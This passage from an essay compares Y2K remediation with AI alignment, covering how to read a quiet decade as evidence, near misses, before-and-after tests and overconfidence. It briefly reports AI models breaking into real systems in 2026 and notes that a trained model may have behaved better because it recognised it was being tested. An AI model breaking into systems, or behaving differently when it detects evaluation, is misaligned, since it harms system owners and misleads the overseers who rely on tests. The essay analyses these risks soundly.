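If they know that someone built superintelligence, the third explanation is ruled out and their belief falls to 38 percent (0.6 ÷ 1.6). If they also know that its developers neglected alignment, so that alignment had only a 10 percent chance of working, their belief falls to 9 percent (0.1 ÷ 1.1). A quiet decade is therefore much more informative if people record how capable the systems were and how much work went into aligning them. GAO could report that the share of critical federal systems ready for 2000 rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999, but there is no such figure for alignment.

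Judging warnings of extinction by their record is also unfair, because nobody would be alive to confirm that one was right. A list of past predictions of human extinction will therefore contain only failures and undecided cases, however good the reasons behind them were.

### Near misses and untreated cases

A near miss can show that a fault is real before anyone knows whether it will lead to a catastrophe. An investigator can then ask what else would have had to go wrong for the fault to cause serious harm. At the eight American airports, the answer was bad weather. Luck had protected the passengers, so it would have been a mistake to treat the mild outcome as evidence that the airports were safe.

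The same question applies to the AI models that broke into real systems in 2026. The incidents are partly reassuring if a safeguard limited the damage and would also hold against a stronger model, but they are a warning if the damage was limited only because the models happened to attack an unimportant target or lacked some ability.

Near misses are useful only if people find and report them. Most large American companies had a Y2K failure before 2000, but the public heard about almost none of them. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. A company or country that reports more incidents than others may have looked harder, as Sweden probably did.

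Comparing treated and untreated cases is easier for AI in one respect, because developers can test the same model before and after alignment training. This is much cleaner than comparing Italy with the United States. OpenAI ran such a test on o3, but the trained model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

Comparing companies is harder. If a developer spent almost nothing on safety and had no serious incident in five years, that wouldn't prove its rivals were wasting their money. Its models may be weaker, or it may have copied safety methods that those rivals developed and published, as late starters did with Y2K repairs. Someone would first have to find out what the company had borrowed.

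Such comparisons also have a limit. The American merchants accidentally tested unrepaired software, and the card companies fixed the resulting problems afterwards. If MIRI is right, the equivalent experiment with an AI system past the capability threshold would be the catastrophe. Useful comparisons therefore have to come from weaker models, and their results may not carry over to more capable ones.

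### One January, two lessons

The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that people can organise across borders to manage problems in the technology they created. Sceptics about AI instead conclude from the lack of major disruption in January 2000 that experts exaggerate. Thomas considers it "completely the wrong conclusion" to ignore expert warnings because the worst predictions about Y2K did not come true.

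The Center's lesson holds for AI only if repairs prevented serious harm in 2000 and alignment can be repaired in a similar way. The sceptics' lesson holds only if the danger was small in 2000 and is small again now. The evidence from Y2K partly supports both claims about 2000, but it doesn't show whether alignment can be repaired in a similar way or whether the danger from AI is small, which are the questions people disagree about.

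Quiggin's explanation of the overspending doesn't easily apply to AI companies. Their incentives mostly encourage too little safety work, because they can lose customers through delay. A regulator or a safety researcher is more like the manager in Quiggin's explanation, since people would blame them more for a disaster than for an unnecessary delay.

Quiggin suggests two remedies that would suit AI. One is to appoint an official sceptic, like the "devil's advocate" who used to argue against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The other is to evaluate programmes properly once they are over. An evaluation of alignment work would be more convincing if the evaluators wrote down beforehand what they expected to see if the work was necessary and if it wasn't. That would make it harder for either side to claim that any outcome proved it right.

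A long run of success can also make people careless. The Sheffield inquiry found that the screening service's good record had led to "a degree of overconfidence" in its procedures and software. PathLAN had worked perfectly for the previous decade, but it had never had to calculate a woman's age in the year 2000. AI developers could make the same mistake if their methods work on every model until one is capable enough to defeat them.
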